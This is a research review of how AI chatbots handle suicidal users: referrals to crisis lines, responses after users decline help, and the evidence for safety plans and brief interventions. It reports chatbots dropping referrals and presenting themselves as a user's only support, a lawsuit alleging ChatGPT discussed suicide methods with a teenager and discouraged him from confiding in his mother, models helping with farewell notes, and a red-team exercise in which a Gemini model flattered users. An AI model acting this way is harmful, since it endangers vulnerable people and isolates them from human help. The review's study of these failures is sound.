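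These figures make it hard for a chatbot to be both reassuring and honest about whether police will come. The low figure is about right for most callers, but the people a chatbot most urgently refers may be closer to the group with the high one. Someone who calls after hearing that police almost never come, and then finds officers at the door, may not trust a chatbot or a hotline again. The figures are also old, and the rate at 988 today may be different.

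The fear has some basis. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* notes that calls to 911, the American emergency number, often bring police to a mental health crisis, and that these visits can end in arrests, injuries and shootings. But an unwanted visit can also save the life of someone who has already taken an overdose. A counselor deciding whether to send help has to weigh both possibilities, usually without seeing the caller.

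The outcome depends partly on who answers the call. In the study of imminent-risk calls, the odds of sending emergency services without the caller's cooperation were more than twice as high for volunteers as for paid staff. Counselors who spent more hours a week answering calls did this less often. Neither the caller nor a chatbot that refers them can choose the counselor.

A chatbot can still explain the rule. According to Spahn and colleagues, crisis services typically contact emergency services only when someone is in immediate danger and the counselor can't agree on a safer plan with them. An honest referral might therefore say:

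> "Most people who contact 988 just talk or text with a counselor. If the counselor thinks your life is in immediate danger and you can't agree on a way to stay safe, they may send emergency services, even if you don't want them to."

This invented message might put off some people whom a more optimistic one would persuade. But it answers the question many of them have, and it won't turn out to be false at the worst moment.

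### Referral or help on the spot

Addiction researchers have compared referral with treatment that starts immediately. D'Onofrio and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency Department–Initiated Buprenorphine/Naloxone Treatment for Opioid Dependence*, randomly assigned 329 opioid-dependent patients at a hospital emergency department to three groups. The first group got a referral to addiction treatment. The second got a short motivational conversation and help from staff in arranging the referral. The third got the conversation and also started on buprenorphine, a medicine that relieves withdrawal and craving, with follow-up at a primary care clinic.

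After 30 days, 78% of the buprenorphine group were in addiction treatment, compared with 45% of those who had the conversation and an arranged referral and 37% of those who had only the referral. The buprenorphine group also reported using illicit opioids on fewer days a week (0.9, compared with 2.4 and 2.3). Urine tests did not show a significant difference between the groups, so the reduction in drug use is less certain than the increase in the number of people in treatment.

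The comparison gave buprenorphine an advantage because the researchers supplied the medicine for ten weeks. These patients only had to continue a treatment they had started, while the others had to find a place in a program and begin. Removing that step was also the point of the trial, because people change their minds, lose the piece of paper or go into withdrawal in the days or weeks between a referral and treatment. But in a later follow-up by the same team, the three groups were about equally likely to be in treatment after six months, when the study no longer supplied the medicine.

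Adding a good conversation to a referral seems to do little by itself to get people into treatment. *Specialty substance use disorder services following brief alcohol intervention* (Glass and colleagues, 2015) combined nine randomized trials with about 1,900 participants. People who had a brief intervention for their drinking were 1.08 times as likely to get alcohol treatment afterward as people in the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.28). Results were no better in the trials where the counselor specifically tried to get the patient into treatment. Brief interventions may still help people drink less without treatment.

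Cost and waiting lists can't fully explain this. *Failure of psychiatric referrals from the pediatric emergency department* describes a trial for children who had screened positive for a mental health problem in an inner-city emergency department. The researchers removed the financial barriers to a first evaluation and had a psychiatrist available for every family who called, but only 10% of the families came. The researchers thought a clinician might have persuaded more of them than the research assistant who made the referral. If so, a chatbot may do no better than the research assistant, since it has less authority than either.

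A chatbot can give some help immediately, though it can't prescribe buprenorphine and suicidal thoughts have no equally simple medicine. The drinker with the sedative needs only a fact, which the chatbot can give without the delay of a referral to a closed pharmacy. For someone who is suicidal, it could start on something useful in the conversation, such as a safety plan, and open a text line in the same window instead of printing a number. It can do this and still give a referral. In the buprenorphine trial, the patients who were treated on the spot also got a referral.

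A French trial will soon provide a more direct comparison of referral and professional support for young people with suicidal thoughts. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign 386 people aged 18 to 25 who contact a prevention service through Facebook Messenger. One group gets a list of services matched to their level of risk. The other chats with a nurse or psychologist, who supports them, works through their reasons for avoiding help and gradually moves them toward ordinary care. The researchers will compare the intensity of suicidal thoughts after three months and expect to publish the first results in early 2027. They will also ask about suicide attempts, but with fewer than 200 people per group they could detect only a very large difference.

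## What happens when the user turns the referral down?

The Koko trial showed that people who have just told a chatbot they are thinking about suicide often don't want a crisis line. Most tests of chatbots check only whether the first reply contains a referral, not what the chatbot does when the person turns it down.

### Why people say no

Help negation may explain why some users turn down a referral. *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation* (Wilson and Deane, 2010) describes it as both a behavior, refusing or avoiding available help, and a way of thinking, in which people who report more distress have weaker intentions to seek help. Among 302 Australian university students, those with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to turn to friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to turn to no one. Depression made most of these links stronger.

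In *Can Hopelessness and Adolescents’ Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help*, Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi found that the beliefs and attitudes of 269 high school students about professional help could account for the pattern for that kind of help. Hopelessness could not account for the pattern, though it seems an obvious explanation, since there is little point in calling if nothing can help. This is fairly encouraging, because a short conversation is more likely to correct a belief about counselors than to cure hopelessness.

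The Koko and Dutch helpline trials didn't fit the pattern, and a review of older age groups, *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, links suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts to more help-seeking. Both patterns could be real. Someone who has been suicidal for years has had many occasions to see a doctor, and may have relatives who insist on it, but still may not want to call anyone tonight. The student studies also measured what people intended at one moment, not what they later did.

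Users commonly turn down a first referral, however the severity of their problem affects their willingness to accept one. A chatbot that has nothing useful to say after they decline is unprepared for most of the people it refers.

### Seventeen chatbots and ten refusals

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026, they ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in total. The simulated user began with one of 15 statements at three levels of severity: a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act.

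When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined ("No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you"). If the next reply still contained a referral, even a passing remark that 988 is always there, the user declined again, up to ten times. After the first reply without a referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history. The researchers defined a chatbot's persistence as the number of refusals after which it still recommended help.

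Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. On this measure, all the chatbots do what the new referral laws require of companion chatbots. They differed widely in how long they kept referring after the user first turned the referral down. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, the most of any chatbot, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01, the fewest. Eight chatbots stopped referring at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth.

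The table shows seven of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. The second and last columns give percentages of conversations, and the others give percentages of replies sent while the user was refusing help.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
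| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91 | 97 | 11 | 26 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 83 | 97 | 98 | 83 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0 | 43 | 98 | 100 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 19 | 84 | 97 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 76 |

The user's level of danger affected how long chatbots persisted less than one would hope. They kept making referrals through an average of 3.0 refusals from a user who wished to be dead and 4.3 from one who intended to act. Severity mattered more after the subject changed, when 40% of users who wished to be dead and 68% of those who intended to act got another referral.

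Low persistence can mean that a chatbot has given up, or that it has only backed off for a while. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped referring at the first "no thanks", but it asked about the user's safety in every reply in that phase and usually brought up outside help again after the user had changed the subject to medieval history. A good counselor might also back off and return to the subject later. Chatbots could not do this while the user was still talking about suicide, because the script changed the subject after the first reply without a referral. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer case of giving up. Once the user mentioned medieval history, it almost never referred them again or asked whether they were safe.

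The same caution applies to the finding that newer versions persist less. Persistence fell between all five pairs of consecutive versions, but only OpenAI's two lines changed much, falling by about half. The two Claude lines had started near zero, and the Gemini line stayed near ten. Even so, GPT-6 Sol referred users again after the change of subject slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had (83% versus 79%), and Claude Opus 5.5 did so more often than Claude Opus 5 (76% versus 59%). Nepal and colleagues don't know why persistence fell.

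Their most worrying result is that the sooner a chatbot stopped making referrals, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17). When one user turned down the crisis lines it had listed, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else. Someone who already intends to turn to no one may take such a reply to mean that a chatbot is enough.

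Part of this correlation is almost inevitable, since a chatbot that stops referring users elsewhere and stays kind has little to offer except itself. The coding is also uncertain. On a shared sample of replies, the model that coded the study labeled 35% as containing this kind of self-presentation, while three other models labeled 15% to 28%. Nobody followed real users to see whether such replies keep them from turning to other people. In a survey by Ueda and colleagues (2026), 28% of the 511 people who had ever seen a mental health professional felt they had gone less often since they began using AI tools for the same purpose, but some of them may have got better or lost their insurance.

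### Why other tests give a different picture

A month after these conversations, another evaluation seemed to show that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", as Nix (2026) put it in TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. The share of suicidal users who got no referral is probably far smaller than the evaluation's headline figure of 35.3%, though the two are easy to confuse.

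For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counselors write the user's side of 718 conversations. A model drafted a checklist for each conversation, and clinicians revised it heavily. Three AI judges checked the replies of 25 models against these checklists. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item about recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources, such as the particular crisis service or safety step that the clinician wanted.

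The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that models offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If that sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they fully recognized (5.5% of 35.3%), which is close to what Nepal and colleagues found.

The remaining differences come partly from scoring. Rein and colleagues grade only the last reply, on the grounds that this is the reply the user experiences. In 21% of the incomplete multi-turn conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out at the end. A chatbot that gives the 988 number in its first message and drops it by its third would pass the first part of Nepal and colleagues' test but could fail Rein and colleagues'. Whether the omission matters is debatable, because the number is still on the screen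 a few lines up.

The users also differ. All 15 of Nepal and colleagues' opening statements refer to death or suicide, most of them bluntly. In DistressBench, 165 of the 718 users only hint at their distress, and the subjects include grief, loneliness and anger. Models missed at least one recognition item in about a third of the conversations, and the 2% estimate leaves all of those out. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in 300 role plays run by the Seattle company Mpathic, each 10 to 15 turns long, the leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. A referral rate near 100% therefore applies to the easiest case, in which a person says outright that they want to die.

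Models may also respond less well in longer conversations, though the evidence is thin. They met 74% of the weighted checklist items in DistressBench's single exchanges and 69% in its longer conversations, nearly all of which had only three turns. The longer tasks may also have been more demanding. In a separate exercise, testers tried to draw one Gemini model into bad behavior over about 40 exchanges and succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations. Most often, the model flattered the user or went along with them. Because the testers were trying to cause these failures, the exercise shows that they can happen in long conversations but not how often they do.

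The largest of the three evaluations comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026, it published more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants, each about 20 messages long. Automated judges checked these conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than older models did.

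This is consistent with the fall in persistence because the two studies measured different things. A model can recommend human help to more people while repeating the advice less often to each person who declines. The studies also covered different periods. The models Transluce tested date back to May 2024, while the two models in each of Nepal and colleagues' pairs came out within about three months of each other. Chatbots could easily have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and still become less persistent over one summer.

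Transluce also found that models sometimes tell a user to seek support but supply suicide-related fiction or other troubling material in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Some still helped with farewell notes. These replies would pass a test that checked only for a hotline number.

Most of these tests use the developers' programming interfaces rather than the apps that people have on their phones. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. So an app may still display a hotline number after the model has stopped mentioning it, but users probably can't count on much more protection than the tests found.

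### Between repeating the number and giving up

A chatbot can fail someone who declines help in two opposite ways. One is to keep recommending outside help, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost every time. It worded each reply differently, so it wasn't pasting in a stock warning, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. Research on reactance suggests that someone who has said no nine times is unlikely to welcome a tenth instruction. They may reasonably conclude that the chatbot wants to be rid of them, and close the window.

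Dropping the referral is gentler than pressing it, but may be more dangerous. The user gets the conversation they asked for, but nobody who could help in person has been told that they are suicidal. If the user then changes the subject, they may feel better, or they may have decided to stop talking about it.

Gatekeeper training shows teachers, coworkers and other laypeople how to respond to someone who may be suicidal. In one widely used program, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), the trainee asks outright whether the person is thinking of suicide, encourages them to accept help, and puts them in touch with someone who can provide it. Much of the persuading is finding out what keeps the person from accepting help and helping to resolve it.

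Of the 8,818 replies in which chatbots urged a refusing user to get help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the user. The scripted user practically invited the question by saying, "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this," and later that no one would ever understand. Some chatbots guessed at an obstacle instead, for example by saying that a service was free and confidential. That is useful to someone worried about money or privacy, but it doesn't answer someone who expects the call to be pointless.

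After "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," a chatbot following the middle course might reply:

> "We can keep talking. I'd also like a person to know how bad tonight is, because I can't come over or check on you later. What puts you off contacting someone?"

This invented reply keeps the conversation open without implying that the chatbot is enough. If the person says they are afraid of the police, the chatbot can explain when a counselor would send police. If the person still refuses the referral, it can ask whether they are safe, encourage them to get away from anything they might use to hurt themselves, and bring up the referral again later. Asking may itself help, though studies of barrier reduction have had mixed results.

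The evidence that gatekeeper training changes outcomes is weaker than its popularity suggests. Wyman and colleagues' 2008 trial in 32 American schools found that QPR made staff more knowledgeable and much more confident, but mainly those who already talked with students about distress went on to identify more suicidal students. Wasserman and colleagues' 2015 trial of about 11,000 European pupils found that training teachers in QPR did not significantly reduce suicide attempts over the following year. A program that taught the pupils themselves about mental health cut attempts by about half.

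Other efforts to encourage help-seeking have had similar results. *Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* describes a randomized trial of a program for students. Participants were later more likely than the control group to say they would seek professional help (odds ratio 1.53), but no more likely to have received any (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.36). Nepal and colleagues cite a review which found that such programs improve attitudes but, on average, don't change behavior.

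These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. A trained teacher may go all year without a student confiding in them, so the training can fail because the teacher never gets the chance to persuade a student to get help. A chatbot is already talking with the suicidal person. But a teacher can walk a student to a counselor, which a chatbot can't do, and that may do more good than anything said. Gatekeeper training is a sensible source of ideas for the second reply, but no one has tested whether a chatbot that follows it connects more people with help.

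### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had played a therapist called Harry, on Rottenberg's laptop. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, but that it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

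Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied causing his death and said in its court response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help while also undermining that advice.

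These cases show that a person can die even after many referrals, but they can't show whether the referrals helped. If repeated referrals prevented half of the deaths that would otherwise occur, the other half would still look like these two, and reporters would seldom hear about the people who eventually called for help. So many suicidal people use ChatGPT that there would be transcripts like these whether its replies were helpful, harmful or neither.

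The transcripts also can't settle whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Sophie Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is plausible, particularly if talking to the chatbot felt like enough. But people hid suicidal plans from their families long before chatbots existed. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), the writer recalls hiding hers at 25, decades ago. She wrote her parents a note, which they never had to read, saying she had kept her plans to herself on purpose. Knowing what ChatGPT changed would require knowing whom Rottenberg would have told without it, and she might not have told anyone.

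Her case does illustrate a limit of the standard referral. She already had a therapist, so advice to see a professional would have been redundant. It is better to ask someone in her position whether the therapist knows and, if not, what makes it hard to tell them.

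## Do prescribed alternatives work?

A chatbot can also suggest something to do alone, which may be the only kind of suggestion a person will accept if they refuse to contact anyone. Suppose a student writes at 1 a.m. that she hates herself and wants to hurt herself. The chatbot might give her a generic tip, such as taking a walk. It might lead her through a five-minute exercise in seeing the day's events differently, which researchers call a single-session intervention. Or it might help her write a plan for the next time she feels this way, similar to what clinicians call a safety plan. These suggestions can look alike in a chat window, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

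### Generic tips and substitutes for self-harm

The activities chatbots suggest may well be good for people. Noetel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of exercise trials found that walking or jogging moderately reduced depression. But people in such trials typically follow a program for weeks, often under supervision. A chatbot's one-line tip leaves the hardest part, getting started, to a person who may have spent the day in bed. The trials are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot helps by telling someone to walk.

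People who self-harm are often told to do something harmless instead. Some substitutes distract the person, while others imitate the sensation of self-harm. In *"These Things Don't Work"* (2020), Wadman and colleagues asked young people in Britain who had self-harmed about such substitutes. Many had found them ineffective, and some saw the imitations as another form of self-harm. The study collected opinions and did not measure outcomes, and a substitute that doesn't help most people may still get someone through a bad hour. But a person who has self-harmed for years has probably already heard the usual suggestions.

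Even well-regarded coping skills can fail to help when people are taught them only briefly. In an American trial of 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts, researchers randomly chose some to be offered a short online course in skills from dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches people to tolerate strong emotions. One of the skills was paced breathing, which chatbots often suggest. Over 18 months, 3.9% of the people offered the course harmed themselves, fatally or not, compared with 3.1% of those who got only their usual care. The difference was statistically significant and amounts to about one more person for every 125 offered the course.

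It isn't clear why. The full therapy lasts for months and includes a therapist, so someone who tries one skill at their worst moment and feels no better may conclude that they are beyond help. But most people who were offered the course never took it, so it's harder to see how the skills themselves could have caused the harm. The result may be partly due to chance. It is still a good reason not to assume that coping tips are harmless, though it doesn't show that breathing exercises are dangerous.

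### Exercises that take a few minutes

A single-session intervention is a program designed to work in one sitting, with or without a therapist. Unlike a tip, it explains an idea and has the person apply it to their own life. *Self-administered single-session interventions for mental health in young people* (2026) reports that young people often say they don't seek help partly because they prefer to deal with problems themselves. Such a program may therefore suit people who turn down referrals.

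*Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025) is an umbrella review of 24 earlier reviews, which covered 415 trials. Twenty of the 24 reported a significant benefit for at least one outcome, but that proportion is less informative than the average effect, because a review that looks at several outcomes has several chances to find a benefit. Across the 12 reviews that combined trials statistically, people who had a single session did better than control groups by an average of about 0.25 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average person who had the session ended up better off than about 60% of the control group.

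This is a useful benefit from a single session, but the outcomes were anxiety, depression, behavior problems, eating problems, substance use and engagement with treatment. They did not include suicide attempts or self-harm. Jessica Schleider, who led the review, also develops single-session programs. In Northwestern University's *When it comes to therapy sessions, sometimes just one can help*, she argues that people who get mental health care most often have just one session, so it should contain something useful. She doesn't think such programs should replace other care.

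The test closest to a chatbot setting took place on the social network Tumblr. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) evaluated three short courses that Koko offered there through its bot. When users searched for any of more than 1,300 terms related to mental health, including slang and deliberate misspellings, Tumblr showed them links to crisis lines and the bot sent them a message. The bot asked them to describe a bad situation they were facing, then directed them to peer support, a crisis line or a course. Users who said they were struggling with self-harm got both a list of crisis lines and a link to the self-harm course.

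| Course | Minutes | What the person practices | Change from start to finish (*d*z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project ABC | 5–8 | Planning an activity that fits their values, and getting past obstacles | Hopelessness −0.81 |
| REFRAME | 5 | Finding a less bleak interpretation of a stressful event | Hopelessness −0.88 |
| Project SAVE | 8 | Coping with self-hatred and urges to self-harm in other ways | Self-hate −0.67; desire to stop self-harm +0.40 |

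People completed the courses 6,179 times and rated them above four stars out of five on average. The changes can't be compared directly with the far smaller 0.25 in the umbrella review, because the Tumblr figures divide the average change by how much the changes varied between people. Without a control group, the figures also include any improvement that would have happened anyway. They leave out everyone who quit, too. Only about 25% to 57% of those who started a course finished it, and those who found it useless were probably more likely to quit.

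Randomized trials of the original half-hour versions give better evidence of the courses' effects. In a trial with 2,452 adolescents, Project ABC reduced hopelessness immediately, and depression three months later, more than a supportive control program did. In a trial with 565 adolescents, Project SAVE reduced self-hatred and strengthened the desire to stop self-harming right after the session, but made no clear difference to how often participants harmed themselves over the next three months. Project SAVE teaches substitutes for self-harm together with an explanation and stories from other teenagers. Since even the full course didn't clearly reduce self-harm, a list of substitutes alone probably won't either.

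A chatbot could easily turn a tip into something closer to Project ABC. It could ask the student what matters most to her instead of telling her to take a walk. If she says her friends do, it could ask what she might do with one of them this week. She might decide to walk to Thursday's lecture with her roommate and, because she usually cancels, arrange it now so that canceling is harder. She would still take a walk, but she would have a reason to go and someone waiting for her.

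### A plan in the person's own words

A safety plan is a short written list of what a person will do when suicidal thoughts return. Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the best-known version, in which a clinician asks questions and the patient supplies the answers. The entries in this example are invented.

| Step | What the person might write |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | "I stop answering messages and go over the same argument all night." |
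| Things I can do alone | "Play the piano with headphones on." |
| People and places that take my mind off it | "The café by the station, or my cousin's flat." |
| People I can ask for help | "My sister. She knows about last year." |
| Professionals and crisis services | "My doctor in the daytime, the text line at night." |
| Making my surroundings safer | "My sister looks after anything I might use to hurt myself." |

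The person works down the list until something helps, and goes straight to emergency help if they can't stay safe. The second row could include a walk, but the person would have chosen it, and the list would already include something else to try if it didn't work.

Safety plans have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. *Safety Planning*, a review of the practice, found no evidence that such contracts reduce suicidal behavior. They may also lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that asks a user to promise to stay safe tonight uses much the same method, and the user may find it easiest to agree and end the chat.

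*Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial comparing the two approaches in 97 American soldiers who had come for an emergency mental health appointment and had recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. A crisis response plan is similar to a safety plan but fits on an index card and leaves out the last row of the table. One group made a standard plan, and another made a plan that also listed their reasons for living. The rest were asked whether they thought they could keep themselves safe if they went home that day.

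Besides that question, the soldiers in the contract group got a risk assessment and supportive listening from a therapist, a card with crisis numbers and a follow-up appointment. Apart from the appointment, this is close to the best reply that many chatbots now give a suicidal user. The trial therefore tested whether a plan adds anything to supportive listening and a referral.

The plans probably do reduce suicide attempts, but the numbers are small. Over six months, 3 of the 65 soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, and one of them died, compared with 5 attempts among the 32 soldiers in the contract group. Allowing for dropouts, Bryan and colleagues estimated the rates at 5% and 19%, a 76% reduction in risk (hazard ratio 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.96). After they adjusted for how suicidal the soldiers were at the start, the interval was 0.06 to 1.18, which includes no effect.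 On the raw counts alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the plans worked no better than the contracts. Two of the researchers also earned money from training people to use these plans.

Suicidal thoughts also declined faster in the soldiers who made a plan, and these soldiers spent fewer days in a psychiatric hospital. *Effect of crisis response planning on patient mood and clinician decision making* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of the trial, found that making a plan reduced negative emotions more within the session. Listing reasons for living didn't clearly make the plan more effective at preventing attempts, but the trial was far too small to rule out a benefit. The researchers had wanted 360 soldiers to test for one.

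### Planning with and without follow-up

The largest single study of safety planning, by Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), was a cohort comparison of 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At five of them, staff made a safety plan with each patient and phoned afterward. The other four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who received planning and calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The hospitals that offered planning may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly their clinics could see people. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) incorrectly describes the study as a randomized trial.

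Another large study, ED-SAFE, compared patients who came to emergency departments in successive periods. Hospitals first provided usual care, then screened everyone for suicide risk, and then added an intervention that included a safety plan and phone calls. AHRQ, the American agency for health care research, reports that the share of patients who attempted suicide was five percentage points lower with the intervention than with usual care. Screening alone had made no difference. This design avoids comparing different hospitals, but other things may have changed between periods.

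Doupnik and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis combined 14 studies of brief interventions in emergency departments and similar settings, with 4,270 patients. The interventions reduced later suicide attempts (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and roughly tripled the odds that patients attended follow-up care, but had no clear effect on depression. The analysis mixed safety planning with other support, such as phone calls and help with arranging appointments, and not all the studies randomized individual patients.

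A newer meta-analysis suggests that weaker study designs don't fully explain the benefit. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (2026) included only randomized trials, all with adults who had already attempted suicide. In the 23 trials that recorded further attempts, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95), almost the same as Doupnik and colleagues'. If 15% of people would otherwise attempt suicide again, this effect would lower the figure to about 11%. But the results varied considerably between trials, and these interventions were also a mixture.

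The main difficulty for a chatbot is that so many of these programs include follow-up calls from a person. Bryan and colleagues note that patients in the veterans' study got an average of 3.7 calls. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (2025), a randomized trial with people leaving jail, the clinician who made the plan aimed to phone at least four times over the next six months. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026), a narrative review, found that safety planning generally seemed more effective as part of wider care than alone. A chatbot can ask the questions and write down the answers, but the calls may provide much of the benefit. The soldiers' trial is the best evidence that a plan from one session can help without follow-up calls, but it recorded only eight attempts.

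*Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth* (Gorka, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to make a crisis response plan by text chat, to make one in person, or to complete a safety plan online without guidance. Two weeks later, about 40% reported no suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. Suicidal thoughts became less severe in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group.

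Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) overstated these results when it announced that text-based planning "helps teens with suicidal thoughts." Every group made some kind of plan, and suicidal thoughts often ease within two weeks anyway. With about 17 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more in the share who no longer had suicidal thoughts. Still, the teenagers in the chat group were more likely to use their plans afterward than those who had met someone in person, so chat seems to be an acceptable way to make a plan, at least for teenagers. The self-guided group's improvement is also weak evidence that some people may need little more than the right questions in the right order, which a chatbot can supply.

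### A short conversation about drinking

Researchers have tested brief advice about alcohol far more thoroughly. Kaner and colleagues' 2018 Cochrane review included 69 trials. After a year, people who had received a brief intervention from a doctor or nurse were drinking about 20 grams of alcohol a week less than people who had received little or nothing (95% confidence interval 12 to 28 grams). That is two and a half British units, or slightly more than a pint of ordinary beer. An earlier edition of the review, with 29 trials, had estimated a reduction of 38 grams. Longer counseling was little or no better than shorter advice.

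Kaner, Bland and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of screening and brief alcohol intervention in primary care (SIPS trial)*, tested how much of the conversation is necessary. They randomly assigned English medical practices to one of three approaches, and 756 patients whose drinking put their health at risk took part. At some practices, patients learned their screening questionnaire result and got a 16-page leaflet. At others, they also got five minutes of structured advice, including a graph comparing their drinking with other people's. At the rest, they got all of this and an appointment for 20 minutes of counseling based on motivational interviewing.

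Six months later, drinking had improved in all three groups, and neither of the longer approaches had worked better than the leaflet. Compared with patients who got only feedback and the leaflet, the odds of no longer drinking at a risky level were 0.85 times as high with brief advice (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.39) and 0.78 times as high with counseling (0.48 to 1.25). The intervals don't rule out a modest benefit from advice or counseling, but both estimates slightly favor the leaflet.

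Patients liked the counseling more and were more likely to say they were trying to cut down (45%, compared with 32% of the leaflet group). If the study had measured only satisfaction or motivation, counseling would have looked more effective than the leaflet.

One explanation is that only 57% of the patients offered counseling came back for it, but the result was the same when Kaner and colleagues counted only patients who had received what their practice was supposed to provide. The doctors and nurses may also have used their counseling skills on patients who were meant to get only a leaflet.

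Researchers disagree about what the trial means. Kaner and colleagues think the feedback and leaflet may have worked, because the leaflet group improved about as much as people usually do after a brief intervention. If so, a longer conversation could add little. Saitz, in *Alcohol Screening and Brief Intervention Not Effective in Clinical Practice*, concludes that brief intervention failed under ordinary conditions. The trial can't settle the question because every patient got at least the leaflet, and people who are drinking unusually heavily at the start of a study often drink less later anyway. The Cochrane review makes a small effect more likely than none, but neither interpretation gives much reason to prefer the longer conversation.

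A chatbot can give feedback and a leaflet's worth of information in a minute, without a second appointment that 43% of people would miss. If a user wonders whether they drink too much, it could offer a short questionnaire, explain the score and suggest one or two ways to cut down. Another twenty minutes discussing how they feel about alcohol probably won't achieve much unless they want to continue.

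Chatbot users may respond differently from the patients in this trial, who had come to the doctor about something else. Kaner and colleagues excluded anyone seeking help with alcohol, and 62% of the patients said they never or only sometimes thought about drinking less. Someone who asks a chatbot about alcohol may be readier to change, or may only want to know whether wine will interfere with their antibiotics.

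### Drugs other than alcohol

Many American states extended brief intervention from alcohol to drugs before anyone had good evidence that it worked (Krupski, Joesch and colleagues, 2012, *Testing the effects of brief intervention in primary care*). The results of two large randomized trials came out in 2014 and were disappointing.

In one of them, Saitz and colleagues randomly assigned 528 primary care patients to a short motivational conversation, a longer one with a follow-up session, or no counseling. *Screening and Brief Intervention for Unhealthy Drug Use*, a review Saitz published the same year, reports that 98% of the patients took part in the six-month follow-up and that drug use did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients in all three groups used their main drug on about 11 or 12 days a month. Too few patients dropped out to explain the result.

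Krupski and colleagues belonged to the team that ran the other trial, which enrolled 868 patients at clinics serving mostly poor people in Washington State. Half had a motivational conversation and a follow-up phone call, while the others got a handout and a list of services. Three months later, days of drug use had fallen from 14.4 to 11.9 a month in the counseling group and from 13.3 to 9.8 in the handout group. As in the English alcohol trial, both groups improved and the conversation added no detectable benefit.

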